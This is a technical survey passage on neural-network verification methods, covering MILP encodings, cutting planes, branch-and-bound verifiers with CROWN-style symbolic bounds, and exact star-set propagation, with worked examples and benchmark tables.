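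"Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming" reports the effect of each technique on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and ε = 0.1. The full verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, almost all of it spent computing bounds, and it didn't branch on over 95% of the images. Without progressive tightening, the average was 7.8 seconds. It rose to 58 seconds, plus an hour of preparation, when the verifier computed bounds once for all possible images instead of for each image's neighbourhood. With a single constant M for both the lower and upper bounds, it rose to 4,598 seconds.

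### How large were the networks?

MIPVerify handled a network with 107,496 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than earlier complete verifiers had. However, the number of ReLUs was a poor predictor of running time.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual | certified | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15.2 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 |
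| MNIST, small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 |
| MNIST, fully connected | certified | 500 | 298 | 312.4 |

Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the network's worst-case error, while adversarial training uses inputs that an attack has found. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one took almost 40 times as long to verify. The smallest network in the table took the longest to verify, and MIPVerify timed out on 16% of its images, with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

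Fewer than 2% of the neurons in the largest network were unstable, and the network misclassified 73% of the unperturbed test images. It is therefore weak evidence that MILP can verify accurate, ordinarily trained networks of that size.

Tjeng and colleagues report that MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a small MNIST network misclassify an image. They took the Reluplex times from another paper, so the comparison isn't controlled. They also ran MIPVerify on a small convolutional network with certified training. In about ten hours on eight CPUs, it determined whether an attack could succeed on each image in the MNIST test set, which gave an exact error under attack of 4.38%. A strong attack had found errors on 4.11% of the images, and the best earlier proof had given an upper bound of 5.82%.

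### What a general solver contributes

MIPVerify and many later tools use the solver Gurobi. Before its search, Gurobi simplifies the program by removing redundant constraints and tightening variable ranges, a step called presolve. During the search, it can process several nodes at once on different CPU cores. It also adds cutting planes, or cuts, which are inequalities that every solution whose binary variables are all 0 or 1 satisfies but some fractional solutions violate.

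Cuts can make branching unnecessary. In the small example, x₁ ≤ 1 implies z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. Since 1 + x₂ is never negative, the ReLU output also satisfies a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. The same argument for the second neuron gives a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without fixing any binary variable. The triangle relaxation gives a looser bound because it uses only the overall range of z₁, not the separate ranges of x₁ and x₂.

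Each of these two cuts involves a single neuron. Solvers also generate more general cuts, such as Gomory cuts, that can combine variables from any layers. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports hard instances on which the best specialised verifiers timed out but a generic solver finished relatively quickly, sometimes without branching, and attributes this mainly to cuts.

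Verification time also depends on the solver. On the small convolutional network with certified training, MIPVerify took an average of 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi, compared with 18.9 with Cbc and 35.8 with GLPK, which are both open source. With GLPK, it timed out on almost 4% of the images.

### Venus and dependency cuts

A general solver works only with variables and inequalities. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) presents Venus, which gives the solver cuts derived from the network's structure. Two unstable neurons are dependent if fixing the state of one also fixes the state of the other.

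Add a neuron with input z₄ = a₁ − a₂ to a second layer of the small network. Both a₁ and a₂ range over [0, 2], so z₄ ranges over [−2, 2] in interval arithmetic, and the new neuron is unstable. If neuron 2 is inactive, a₂ is 0 and z₄ equals a₁, which is never negative. So neuron 4 must then be active. As a cut, this is

δ₂ + δ₄ ≥ 1.

This constraint excludes one of the four on/off combinations of the two neurons, as well as fractional values such as δ₂ = δ₄ = 0.3. By the same reasoning, neuron 4 is inactive whenever neuron 1 is, which gives δ₄ ≤ δ₁. Dependencies also occur within a layer. If two neurons have inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, the second must be active whenever the first is.

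Venus looks for dependencies while Gurobi is searching. Fixing a neuron tightens the bounds on later ones, so more dependencies appear further down the search tree. Their cuts apply only below the node where Venus found them. Since the analysis takes time and each cut makes the LPs larger, Venus runs it rarely. In the MNIST experiment, Venus worked best when it ran the analysis at about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities that Gurobi gave it.

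Venus also splits the input set into smaller boxes when this stabilises enough neurons, and several workers solve the resulting MILPs in parallel. Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with Marabou, NSVerify (a plain MILP verifier) and Neurify (which combines symbolic bounds with case splits). They used only fully connected networks and set time limits of one hour per query and 24 hours per benchmark.

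| Tool | MNIST: solved of 100 | CIFAR-10: solved of 100 | ACAS Xu: solved of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 100 | 100 | 170 |
| NSVerify | 95 | 100 | 6 |
| Neurify | 65 | 76 | 167 |
| Marabou | 0 | 0 | 156 |

Venus was 4.5 times as fast as NSVerify in total time on MNIST and 8 times as fast on CIFAR-10. Dependency cuts account for only part of this speedup. On ACAS Xu, Botoeva and colleagues switched off the dependency analysis and credited input splitting for Venus's advantage over NSVerify.

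On MNIST, they also tested the techniques separately. Dependency cuts reduced the average time from 38 to 26 seconds on the images that every version solved, but left two of the 100 images unsolved. Cuts that use the ranges of a neuron's individual inputs, like those that gave y ≤ 2 above, reduced that average only to 36 seconds, but with them the verifier solved all 100 images. The version with all techniques had the lowest total time.

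### What limits the solver on convolutional layers

The size of a MILP depends on the number of neurons, so a convolutional layer can produce a large MILP even though it has few weights. A layer with 32 filters of size 3×3 has 21,632 neurons on a 28×28 image. Each unstable neuron adds a binary variable and four inequalities, and the solver solves an LP of this size at every node of the search tree. If the verifier uses LPs to bound the neurons, it also solves up to two per neuron before the search starts.

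Zhang and colleagues cite a speed-up of two to three orders of magnitude, especially on large networks, from using specialised bound propagation instead of giving the problem directly to a standard solver. A MILP solver can also lose the advantage of its cutting planes on larger networks, because it may not return any before the timeout, according to Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. MIPVerify was fast on convolutional networks because certified training had left few of their neurons unstable.

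### MILP as a component

Plain MILP solving is no longer the leading approach. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that the top competition tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound and no longer rely solely on a compact MILP. The remaining MILP verifiers often use bound propagation too. *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) reports that they frequently compute l and u by symbolic interval propagation, which passes linear bounds through the layers.

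None of the 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* has mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) as its main method, but three include it. α-β-CROWN, the winner, uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks and computes the bounds for it with its own bound propagation. Bright, a branch-and-bound verifier, lets users send subproblems to a MILP solver under certain conditions. Vibecheck, which came second, includes MILP solving among several techniques. A tool that needs a Gurobi licence doesn't necessarily use MILP. NeuralSAT, for example, uses Gurobi to solve linear programs.

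A MILP solver can also supply cuts to another verifier. Zhang and colleagues turn off the solver's branching and use it to generate cuts on the CPU, while a GPU runs branch and bound with those cuts. In 2022, this method verified twice as many instances of one hard benchmark as the best tool of the 2021 competition. To avoid depending on the solver for large networks, Zhou and colleagues derive cuts from the search itself. If a subproblem with neurons 1 and 3 inactive contains no counterexample, they add δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1. This cut has the same form as a dependency cut and excludes the same patterns as a learned clause in NeuralSAT. Because it is a linear inequality, it can also tighten the bounds of other subproblems before the verifier has split on either neuron.

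Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, show that some neurons in the last hidden layer need no binary variable even when they are unstable. In the small example, both neuron outputs have positive weights in y. When the LP minimizes y, it therefore sets each a to the larger of 0 and z, which is exactly the ReLU, and finds the true minimum of 0 without binaries. When it maximizes y, it sets each a to the top of the triangle, so both binaries are necessary. Each unstable neuron in that layer needs a binary for only one of the two bounds, which halves the layer's total across both.

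Within a single MILP, this saving is not possible for earlier hidden layers. Xu and colleagues' verifier, LayerABS, treats each layer in turn as the last one when computing that layer's bounds. They report that the encoding alone reduced verification time by up to 34.4% compared with a standard MILP, and that LayerABS reduced it by up to 58.3% compared with MIPVerify. Both figures are maximums, so typical reductions are smaller.

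## How do branch-and-bound verifiers with symbolic bounds work?

A branch-and-bound verifier runs its own search instead of handing the instance to an SMT or MILP solver. It keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the full input set, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a case from the list.
2. It splits the case into smaller ones that together cover it.
3. For each new case, it computes an upper bound on y and also tries out some inputs.
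4. If one of those inputs violates the property, the answer is sat. If the upper bound rules out a violation, the verifier discards the case. Otherwise the case goes onto the list.

When the list is empty, the answer is unsat. The scheme comes from optimisation, where it dates from 1960, and Bunel and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. The general form searches for the exact optimum and stops when the best value found and the best proven bound are almost equal. A verifier only has to determine which side of the threshold the optimum is on, so it can discard many cases long before computing their exact maximum.

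Bunel and colleagues also show that earlier complete methods are special cases of this scheme, with different choices for each step.

| Method | What it splits | How it bounds a case | How it finds counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | a ReLU it has repaired too often | simplex with a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u | by repairing violated ReLUs |
| Planet | any undecided ReLU | LP with triangles | by completing an on/off pattern |
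| MILP solver | a fractional binary variable | LP relaxation with cuts | from solutions where all binaries are 0 or 1 |

Reluplex's relaxation lacks the sloping upper side of the triangle, so on the small network it allows y to reach 4 instead of 3 when the solver ignores the negated property. The four steps do not include the conflict analysis used in Reluplex and Planet, so a plain branch-and-bound verifier treats its cases as independent.

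### Two ways to split the small network

Take the property y ≤ 2.5 again. The triangle bound for the whole square is 3, so the verifier has to split.

One option is to split on a ReLU, first on z₁ and then on z₂. This gives the same tree of five cases as the MILP solver's, with the same bounds. The case z₁ ≥ 0 needs the second split because the triangle for the second neuron keeps its bound at 3:

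y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

The three cases at the ends of the tree all have a bound of 2, so the verifier can discard them.

The verifier can instead cut the input square into smaller boxes. It then recomputes every neuron over a smaller range, which shrinks the triangles.

| Case | Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 3 |
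| x₁ ≤ 0 | [−2, 1] | [−2, 1] | 4/3 |
| x₁ ≥ 0 | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] | 8/3 |
| x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | 2.5 |
| x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 | [−1, 1] | [0, 2] | 2.5 |

For x₁ ≤ 0, interval arithmetic would be enough, since it gives y ≤ 2. The last two bounds are just low enough to prove the property.

Input splitting also needs five bounds here, but it can't prove the property y ≤ 2, whose limit equals the true maximum of y. ReLU splitting proves this property with the same five cases. With input splitting, some box always contains the corner (1, 1), where y = 2. If that box is a square with side h, its upper bound on y is 2 + h/2. This bound gets closer to 2 as the box shrinks but never reaches it, so the search doesn't end. A property that holds with some margin avoids this problem.

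Bunel and colleagues give two reasons for splitting input ranges instead of fixing ReLUs. Splitting a range produces two boxes, neither of which can be empty, whereas fixing a ReLU can produce a case that no input satisfies. Smaller input ranges also tighten the bounds in every layer, while fixing a ReLU may not tighten those in earlier layers. The drawback is that a network with many inputs has many ranges to split.

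### Passing linear bounds backwards

The search can be fast only if each bound is quick to compute. Bunel and colleagues computed their bounds with an LP solver. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, each LP took more than 2 seconds, or fewer than 1,800 LPs per hour. On a smaller version with 1,226 ReLUs, each took 0.17 seconds.

CROWN replaces the LP by a chain of substitutions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe it as a way of passing a linear bound from the output back to the inputs. The result is a symbolic bound, meaning a linear function of the inputs instead of a single number. To find an upper bound on y, CROWN starts with y as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs,

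y = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

and replaces each output aⱼ by a linear function of the neuron's input zⱼ:

- If the neuron is stable, aⱼ is either zⱼ or 0.
- If it is unstable and wⱼ is positive, CROWN uses the upper side of the triangle.
- If it is unstable and wⱼ is negative, a larger aⱼ would make y smaller, so CROWN needs a lower bound. It uses aⱼ ≥ αⱼzⱼ, where αⱼ can be any number from 0 to 1.

Each zⱼ is itself a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN substitutes that function and repeats the step until only inputs remain. This gives y ≤ p·x + q for some vector p and number q. If every input lies within ε of a point x₀, the maximum of the right-hand side is

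p·x₀ + ε‖p‖₁ + q,

where ‖p‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of p's entries. On the small network, the procedure gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, as in the first triangle calculation.

The choice of α matters as soon as a negative weight appears. The neuron with input z₃ = 2.5 − a₁ − a₂ is an example. To find its largest value, CROWN needs lower bounds on a₁ and a₂. With the same α for both, it gets

z₃ ≤ 2.5 − α(z₁ + z₂) = 2.5 − 2αx₁ ≤ 2.5 + 2α.

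The bound is 4.5 with α = 1, 3.5 with α = ½, and 2.5, which is exact, with α = 0. The best α depends on the network and the quantity to bound, so a later version, α-CROWN, improves the α values by gradient ascent. It can stop at any time because every α from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound.

Constructing the triangles requires lower and upper bounds for every unstable neuron. CROWN computes these the same way it bounds the network's output, treating each neuron in turn as the output of a smaller network. DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) works on the same principle, and Wang et al. report results for the two methods under a joint name.

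One backward pass consists of matrix multiplications and takes about as much computation as running the network. An LP solver is slower because it must optimize over all the neurons at once. Wang and colleagues say the backward pass is faster by a few orders of magnitude, although part of that comes from GPUs, which speed up matrix multiplications but not LP solvers.

### Adding the splits with multipliers

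Inside a search tree, CROWN can use the fact that a split neuron is now linear, but it still takes the maximum over the whole input box, including inputs that the splits have excluded.

For example, a neuron with input z₅ = x₁ − ½ added to the first layer of the small network is unstable, because z₅ ranges over [−1.5, 0.5]. When z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, adding these two inequalities gives 2x₁ ≤ 0, so z₅ is at most −½ and the neuron must be inactive. CROWN still computes an upper bound of 0.5 for z₅.

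β-CROWN solves this problem with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way of moving a constraint into the function to optimise. It subtracts multiples of z₁ and z₂, with β₁ and β₂ both at least 0:

z₅ ≤ x₁ − ½ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂ = (1 − β₁ − β₂)x₁ + (β₂ − β₁)x₂ − ½.

The inequality is valid because z₁ and z₂ are never positive in this case, so subtracting a multiple of them cannot lower the right-hand side. For a neuron on the active side of a split, β-CROWN adds the multiple instead. Setting β₁ = β₂ = 0 gives CROWN's bound of 0.5. When both are ½, the inputs cancel and the bound drops to −½, which proves that neuron 5 is inactive.

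In a deep network, β-CROWN adds these terms at each layer during the backward pass. The final bound on y has the form

max y ≤ min over β ≥ 0 of [ max over the input box of (p + Pβ)·x + r·β + q ],

where the matrix P and the vector r come from the same substitutions as p and q. The inner maximum again has a simple formula, and gradient steps improve α and β together. As with α, every permitted β gives a correct bound, so an early stop costs only tightness.

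Wang and colleagues prove that with the best α and β, the bound equals the optimum of the LP with triangles and split constraints, as long as the bounds on the individual neurons stay fixed. In principle, β-CROWN can therefore match that LP with less computation. It can also give a tighter bound, because it can tighten the neurons' bounds during the optimisation, while the LP keeps them fixed. Full optimisation would need a separate set of variables for every neuron, so β-CROWN shares one set among the neurons of a layer.

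The multipliers are also necessary for completeness. Without them, a verifier might split neuron 5 in the case above and create a new case with z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 and z₅ ≥ 0, which contains no inputs. CROWN can't recognise an empty case, so a search based on it alone may end with all neurons split and some cases still open. With multipliers of t/2 for neurons 1 and 2 and t for neuron 5, the added terms sum to

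t(z₅ − z₁/2 − z₂/2) = −t/2.

The upper bound on y can thus fall by any amount, which is only possible if the case is empty.

Bounds that are faster to compute change how the search proceeds. On 100 properties of a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with an LP-based verifier that uses the same splitting rule.

| Bounds from | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
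|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |

This works out to about 2.3 seconds per branch for the LP solver and less than half a millisecond for β-CROWN. The comparison overstates the effect of the algorithm because β-CROWN ran on a GPU and processed many cases at once, and the LP figures came from an earlier paper.

### How the main verifiers differ

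BaBSB and BaBSR, both by Bunel and colleagues, compute the final bound with LPs that use the triangle relaxation. BaBSB, meant for small networks, splits inputs and also solves LPs to recompute the bounds on individual neurons in each new subproblem. BaBSR splits ReLUs and is meant for networks with large convolutional layers, where solving that many LPs would take too long. It instead bounds each neuron with both interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's fast backward pass, and keeps the tighter bound.

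Recomputing these bounds seems to be worth the time on small networks. Another verifier in the same study, reluBaB, uses Planet's splits and relaxation but rebuilds the relaxation for every case, and it clearly outperformed Planet on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Bunel and colleagues attribute this to the rebuilding. But reluBaB also used the Gurobi solver while Planet used GLPK, which may be slower, so the difference in solvers could explain part of the gap.

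ReluVal, an early verifier with symbolic bounds, passes a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs forwards through the layers. This method, called symbolic interval propagation, tracks some dependencies that ordinary intervals lose. ReluVal splits inputs, using the gradient of the output to estimate which input has the most influence. Its successor Neurify also ranks its choices by gradient, but it splits ReLUs and bounds the cases with an LP solver. Bunel and colleagues note that neither tool has a particular search order.

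Henriksen and Lomuscio introduced VeriNet in 2020. It combines symbolic intervals with ReLU splits and puts more effort into finding counterexamples through adversarial search, the kind of method an attacker would use to find a misclassified input. Its 2021 splitting rule, DeepSplit, also accounts for the indirect effect that splitting a neuron has through later neurons.

PyRAT comes from the French research organisation CEA, which has developed it since 2019. According to Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, it can represent the possible values of a layer as boxes, as zonotopes, as zonotopes with extra inequalities, or with its own version of DeepPoly. A zonotope writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each between −1 and 1. In the small example x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so that

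z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂,  z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂.

The sum z₁ + z₂ is then exactly 2ε₁, whereas intervals would give [−4, 4]. Linear layers cause no loss of precision at all. An unstable ReLU does, because its graph isn't a straight line. A common solution is to enclose the graph in a band with parallel sides, here between z/2 and z/2 + 1, and to give each neuron a new noise symbol for its position in the band:

y = (z₁ + ½ + ½ + z₂)/2 + ½ + ½(ε₃ + ε₄) = ε₁ + 1 + ½(ε₃ + ε₄).

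The centre is 1 and the noise can add or subtract at most 2, so y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound matches the triangle bound, but the lower bound is looser than the triangle bound of 0.

PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones, according to its developers in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It can use a GPU for the ReLU splits, but its developers entered it on the CPU machine that year.

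| Verifier | Bounds a case with | Splits | Chooses the split by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | LP, with neuron bounds from LPs | inputs | fast bounds on both halves |
| BaBSR | LP, with neuron bounds from faster methods | ReLUs | a score from one backward pass |
| ReluVal | symbolic intervals | inputs | gradient |
| Neurify | LP | ReLUs | gradient |
| VeriNet | symbolic intervals | ReLUs | direct and indirect effects |
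| PyRAT | mainly zonotopes | inputs or ReLUs | ReCIPH, a heuristic for inputs |
| β-CROWN | backward linear bounds with multipliers | ReLUs | BaBSR's score or a refinement of it |

The verifiers by Bunel and colleagues look for counterexamples in simpler ways than VeriNet. BaBSB runs the network on random inputs from each case, while BaBSR runs it on the input at which the LP reaches its optimum. For the false property y ≤ 1.9, BaBSR finds a counterexample before any split, because the relaxed maximum of x₁ + 2 is at x₁ = 1, and every input in the square with x₁ = 1 gives y = 2.

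### Choosing what to split

A simple rule for input splitting is to halve the longest side of the box. BaBSB instead tries halving each input's range, computes a fast bound for both halves, and splits the input whose worse half has the best bound.

The two rules split different inputs of the small network once the search reaches the case x₁ ≥ 0. There x₂ has the longer range, and halving it gives the bounds 2.5 and 2.5 from the table above. Halving x₁ again gives 1.8 for x₁ ≤ ½ and 2.4 for x₁ ≥ ½, so BaBSB splits x₁. Both splits prove y ≤ 2.5, but only splitting x₁ proves y ≤ 2.45 without further splits. For each decision, BaBSB computes two fast bounds per input, or 10 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 1,568 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

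BaBSB solved 98.4% of the ACAS Xu properties within an hour. Bunel and colleagues attribute a significant part of its lead over earlier tools to its splitting rule, the only difference between BaBSB and their verifier with the longest-side rule. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB averaged 1.81 seconds per case, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex. BaBSB was still much faster overall, because better splits and tighter bounds left it with far fewer cases.

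Trying out every ReLU in the same way would take too long on a large network. BaBSR therefore estimates the benefit of each split with a score,

s = | min(ρνb, (ρ − 1)νb) + h·max(ν, 0) |,

where ρ = u/(u − l) and h = −ul/(u − l). Here b is the neuron's bias, and ν is the coefficient of its output in the backward pass. The number h is the height of the triangle's upper side at z = 0, where the true output is 0. The second term therefore measures how much looseness the neuron adds to the bound, and the first estimates how the split changes the contribution of the bias.

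In the small example, both neurons have ν = 1, b = 0 and h = 1, so each has a score of 1. A neuron with no influence on y has ν = 0 and a score of 0, so BaBSR would have avoided splitting the ten irrelevant neurons in the earlier clause-learning example.

A single backward pass computes ν for all neurons, so the time needed to compute the scores hardly depends on how many ReLUs are unstable. But the scores ignore how a split changes the terms of earlier layers. Bunel and colleagues also found that splitting in the sparsest convolutional layer often did little for the bound. BaBSR avoids splitting in that layer until all other scores are small, and then uses other rules, such as a random choice.

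Filtered smart branching (FSB) refines this method by taking the few neurons with the best BaBSR scores, computing actual bounds for their splits, and choosing the split with the largest improvement. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN with both rules on the CIFAR-10 network mentioned above. FSB reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds. Only the splitting rule changed, so this result is better evidence of the rule's importance than a comparison between different tools.

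### Choosing which case to examine next

The order in which the verifier examines cases matters most when the property fails, because the search can stop at the first counterexample. If the property holds, the verifier has to prove it in every case anyway. Bunel and colleagues always choose the case with the worst bound next. Zhou and colleagues write that the order does not affect the total running time of a standard search such as β-CROWN's, and that developers slightly prefer depth-first search because it uses memory more efficiently.

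Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, present ABONN, which steers the search towards likely counterexamples. It gives every open case the score

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · m/m_min,

where K is the number of ReLUs, m is the case's negative margin according to the bound, and m_min is the most negative margin. A case scores highly if the bound suggests a large violation, or if the violation persists after many splits, when the relaxation has become tighter. The default λ = 0.5 gives both equal weight.

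ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. At each branching point, it adds a bonus to the score of the side with fewer explored cases and follows the side with the higher total. Without this bonus, the search could get stuck in an unpromising part of the tree.

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 robustness problems, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. They used an eight-core machine and list no GPU. The baseline used the same bounds and splitting rule but explored the tree level by level.

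| Network | Problems | Baseline solved | α-β-CROWN solved | ABONN solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, Base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, Deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |

ABONN solved slightly fewer MNIST problems than the baseline and about three to four times as many CIFAR-10 problems. The CIFAR-10 gain is large, but it is limited evidence because a level-by-level search is a weak baseline for finding counterexamples and α-β-CROWN is designed for GPUs. The test problems were also chosen for medium difficulty, judged by the size of the baseline's search trees.

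On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, ABONN was faster even on properties that hold. Fukuda and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the new order leads to better splits, but they leave the question to future work.

### Learning from closed cases

When a plain branch-and-bound verifier closes a case, it learns nothing about the others. BICCOS is the method by Zhou and colleagues that turns closed cases into cuts such as δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1. In general, if a closed case has the neurons in a set A active and those in a set I inactive, the cut is

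(sum of δⱼ for j in A) − (sum of δⱼ for j in I) ≤ |A| − 1,

where δⱼ is the binary variable of neuron j and |A| is the number of neurons in A.

Such a cut is useless at first within the same search tree. In the small example, the case with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive gives the cut δ₁ − δ₂ ≤ 0. Every other case in the tree already satisfies this cut because it has either neuron 1 inactive or neuron 2 active.

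BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the remaining ones still close the case. Here it can drop neuron 1, because z₂ ≤ 0 alone gives y ≤ 2. The new cut is δ₂ ≥ 1, which also applies to cases where the verifier hasn't split neuron 2. NeuralSAT learned the same fact as a clause.

Short cutting planes are easiest to derive from cases near the root, which have few splits. BICCOS therefore searches level by level, the order that ABONN was designed to replace. Before the main search, it also grows several small trees with different splits and shares the cuts among them.

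Zhou and colleagues compared four versions of α-β-CROWN on a server with an H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores. The table shows the percentage of instances each version verified.

| Benchmark | No cuts | Cuts from a MILP solver | Cuts from closed cases | Automatic combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| cifar100-2024 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

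On oval22, the MILP solver's cuts helped more than those from closed cases. On the other two benchmarks, whose networks have 14 to 32 million parameters, the MILP solver produced no cuts in time, and the cuts from closed cases added about three percentage points.

The cuts also often shrink the search tree. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, an average of 169 cuts reduced the average number of cases from about 63,800 to 18,600. On another, the average number of cases rose from about 1,600 to 26,600. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cuts may help less on some problems. Each average covers only the instances that version of the verifier solved, so the rise may also come from additional hard instances verified with cuts.

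To test the cuts without the GPU-based bound calculation, Zhou and colleagues gave them to an ordinary MILP solver. They report that the solver with these cuts outperformed Venus2, the successor to Venus, although Venus2 also splits the problem into several stronger MILPs.

The Clip-and-Verify technique removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and uses what remains to tighten the neurons' bounds. It works with both input and ReLU splits. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α-β-CROWN team states that Clip-and-Verify more than halved both problem size and running time when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system is stable.

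## How do verifiers that propagate exact sets work?

A verifier that uses exact set propagation passes the whole input set through the network layer by layer, splitting it into cases at every unstable ReLU. Together, the resulting output sets contain exactly the outputs the network can produce. If none of them contains a violation, the property holds. This method computes each case's outputs exactly, whereas branch and bound only needs an upper bound for each case.

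The speed of exact set propagation depends on how the verifier stores its sets. An early method stored them as polytopes, which are convex sets with flat faces. It took between four minutes and over an hour on a few easy ACAS Xu instances, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021). Multiplying such a polytope by a weight matrix is slow because the verifier has to convert between describing it by its faces and by its corners. The later tools nnenum and NNV use star sets, which avoid this conversion.

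### Star sets

A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix V with basis vectors v₁, …, vₚ as its columns, and a polytope P defined by linear inequalities on p variables α. It represents the set

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₚvₚ : α in P }.

At the input layer, c is zero, V is the identity matrix and P is the input set, so the α are simply the inputs. Three operations are then enough to verify a ReLU network, and *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) proves that they are exact:

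- A layer with weights W and biases b turns c into Wc + b and V into WV. P stays the same.
- To add an inequality h·x ≤ g, the verifier adds (hV)α ≤ g − h·c to P and leaves c and V alone.
- To check whether the set is empty, the verifier checks whether P is empty, which takes one LP. Finding the largest value of a linear function also takes one LP.

An affine layer therefore requires only matrix multiplication. At a ReLU, the verifier determines which signs the neuron's input z can have. If z is never negative, the star stays the same. If z is never positive, the verifier sets that neuron's entry in c and its row in V to zero. If both signs are possible, it makes two copies of the star, adds the constraint z ≥ 0 to one and z ≤ 0 to the other, and sets the neuron to zero in the second copy.

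In the small network, the first layer sets the rows of V to (1, 1) and (1, −1) and leaves P as the input square. The first ReLU splits P along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0, and the second splits both halves along the other diagonal, x₁ = x₂.

| Signs | Corners of the piece | Output | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2x₁ | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
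| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

y is below 2.5 on every piece, so the property y ≤ 2.5 holds. The property y ≤ 1.9 is false, and adding the constraint y > 1.9 to each piece gives every counterexample instead of just one. In the first triangle, for example, the counterexamples are the points with x₁ > 0.95.

Branch and bound proved y ≤ 2.5 with three final cases, because its bound for z₁ ≤ 0 covered two of the four triangles at once. Plain enumeration visits all four triangles, and would do so even for y ≤ 100, which interval arithmetic proves immediately.

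### How nnenum enumerates the pieces

*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes the exact mode of the CPU verifier nnenum. In this mode, nnenum keeps a list of unfinished star sets and records the layer and neuron each has reached. It repeatedly takes one set from the list, processes one neuron, and puts one or two sets back. Once a set has passed through the whole network, nnenum checks it for violations. Each finished set belongs to one on/off pattern, which Bak and colleagues call a path. Their improvements change the order of the search and reduce the work per neuron, but they don't reduce the number of paths.

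The original star-set method worked layer by layer, so it reached the outputs late. nnenum searches depth-first, following one set to the outputs before it returns to the others. This saves memory and often finds a violation early.

Most of the remaining time goes into determining the sign of each neuron's input, z. The slowest version made two copies of the star and used an LP to check whether each was empty. Computing the minimum and maximum of z, also with two LPs, was faster. nnenum usually needs only one of these LPs because it stores the values for one actual network input from the set. If z is positive for that input, nnenum only has to compute the lower bound. The neuron is active if that bound is at least 0 and unstable if it is negative.

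Zonotopes can remove the last LP as well. A zonotope is a star set in which P is a box with every α between −1 and 1. The maximum of h·x over it is

h·c + |h·v₁| + … + |h·vₚ|,

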